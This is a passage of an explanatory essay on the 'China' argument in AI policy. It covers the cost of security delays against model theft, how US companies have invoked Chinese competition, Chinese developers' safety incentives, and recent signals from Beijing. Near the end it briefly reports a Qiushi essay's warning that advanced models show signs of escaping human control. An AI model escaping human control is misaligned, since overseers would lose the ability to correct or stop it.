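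A country also has to be able to keep its lead, so the China objection can be a reason to spend more time on security. OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet reliably stop the most capable intelligence services from stealing their models, so an American company that rushes may be building a model for China as well. Six weeks of extra security work uses up 15% of a nine-month lead. If no rival has an equally good but less secure model, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of losing the whole lead to theft by at least roughly 15 percentage points.

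### How companies have used the argument

American technology companies have long warned that regulation would help China. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which included a prepared response that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in 2023 that the idea of a race with China helped companies win public support and resist regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work.

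Companies draw different conclusions from the same rivalry, usually ones that suit their business. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, disagree about chip sales to China. The Decoder describes Amodei's June essay as Cold War logic because it presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that shuts autocracies out of its supply chains.

This record is a reason to check the argument carefully when a company makes it, but an argument that serves a company's interests can still be true. Motives are also hard to judge, since critics accused the same companies of trying to avoid rules when they warned about China and of wanting a cartel when they asked for a slowdown. The argument is more convincing when acting on it costs the company something. Anthropic gave up hundreds of millions of dollars by refusing Chinese-owned customers, while OpenAI's 2025 requests would only have saved it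 money.

### Chinese companies and signals from Beijing

Chinese developers compete with each other too, and they have somewhat different incentives to be careful. Since 2023 they have needed a government security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The assessment gives them a strong reason to control political content, but less reason to prevent a foreign hacker from misusing a model. Many publish their models' weights to win users abroad, and they can't monitor a model once others have downloaded it. They also have fewer chips than their American rivals, so they give up more when they spend computing power on safety research.

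In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary safety commitments similar to those of American companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for these three developers range from D- to F, which suggests that the commitments have led to little public evidence of safety work.

If the Chinese government decides to act, it can order the country's leading developers to take the same precaution, so none of them would lose customers at home to a less careful Chinese rival. American companies lack this advantage because they have to persuade Congress or risk an antitrust case before they can all slow down.

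Beijing shows some signs of taking the danger more seriously. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control and that rapid self-improvement could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

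An essay doesn't restrain any company, and the planning agency hasn't said how strict its standards would be. A rule requiring Alibaba or DeepSeek to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights would be a stronger signal, because the companies could lose foreign users as a result.
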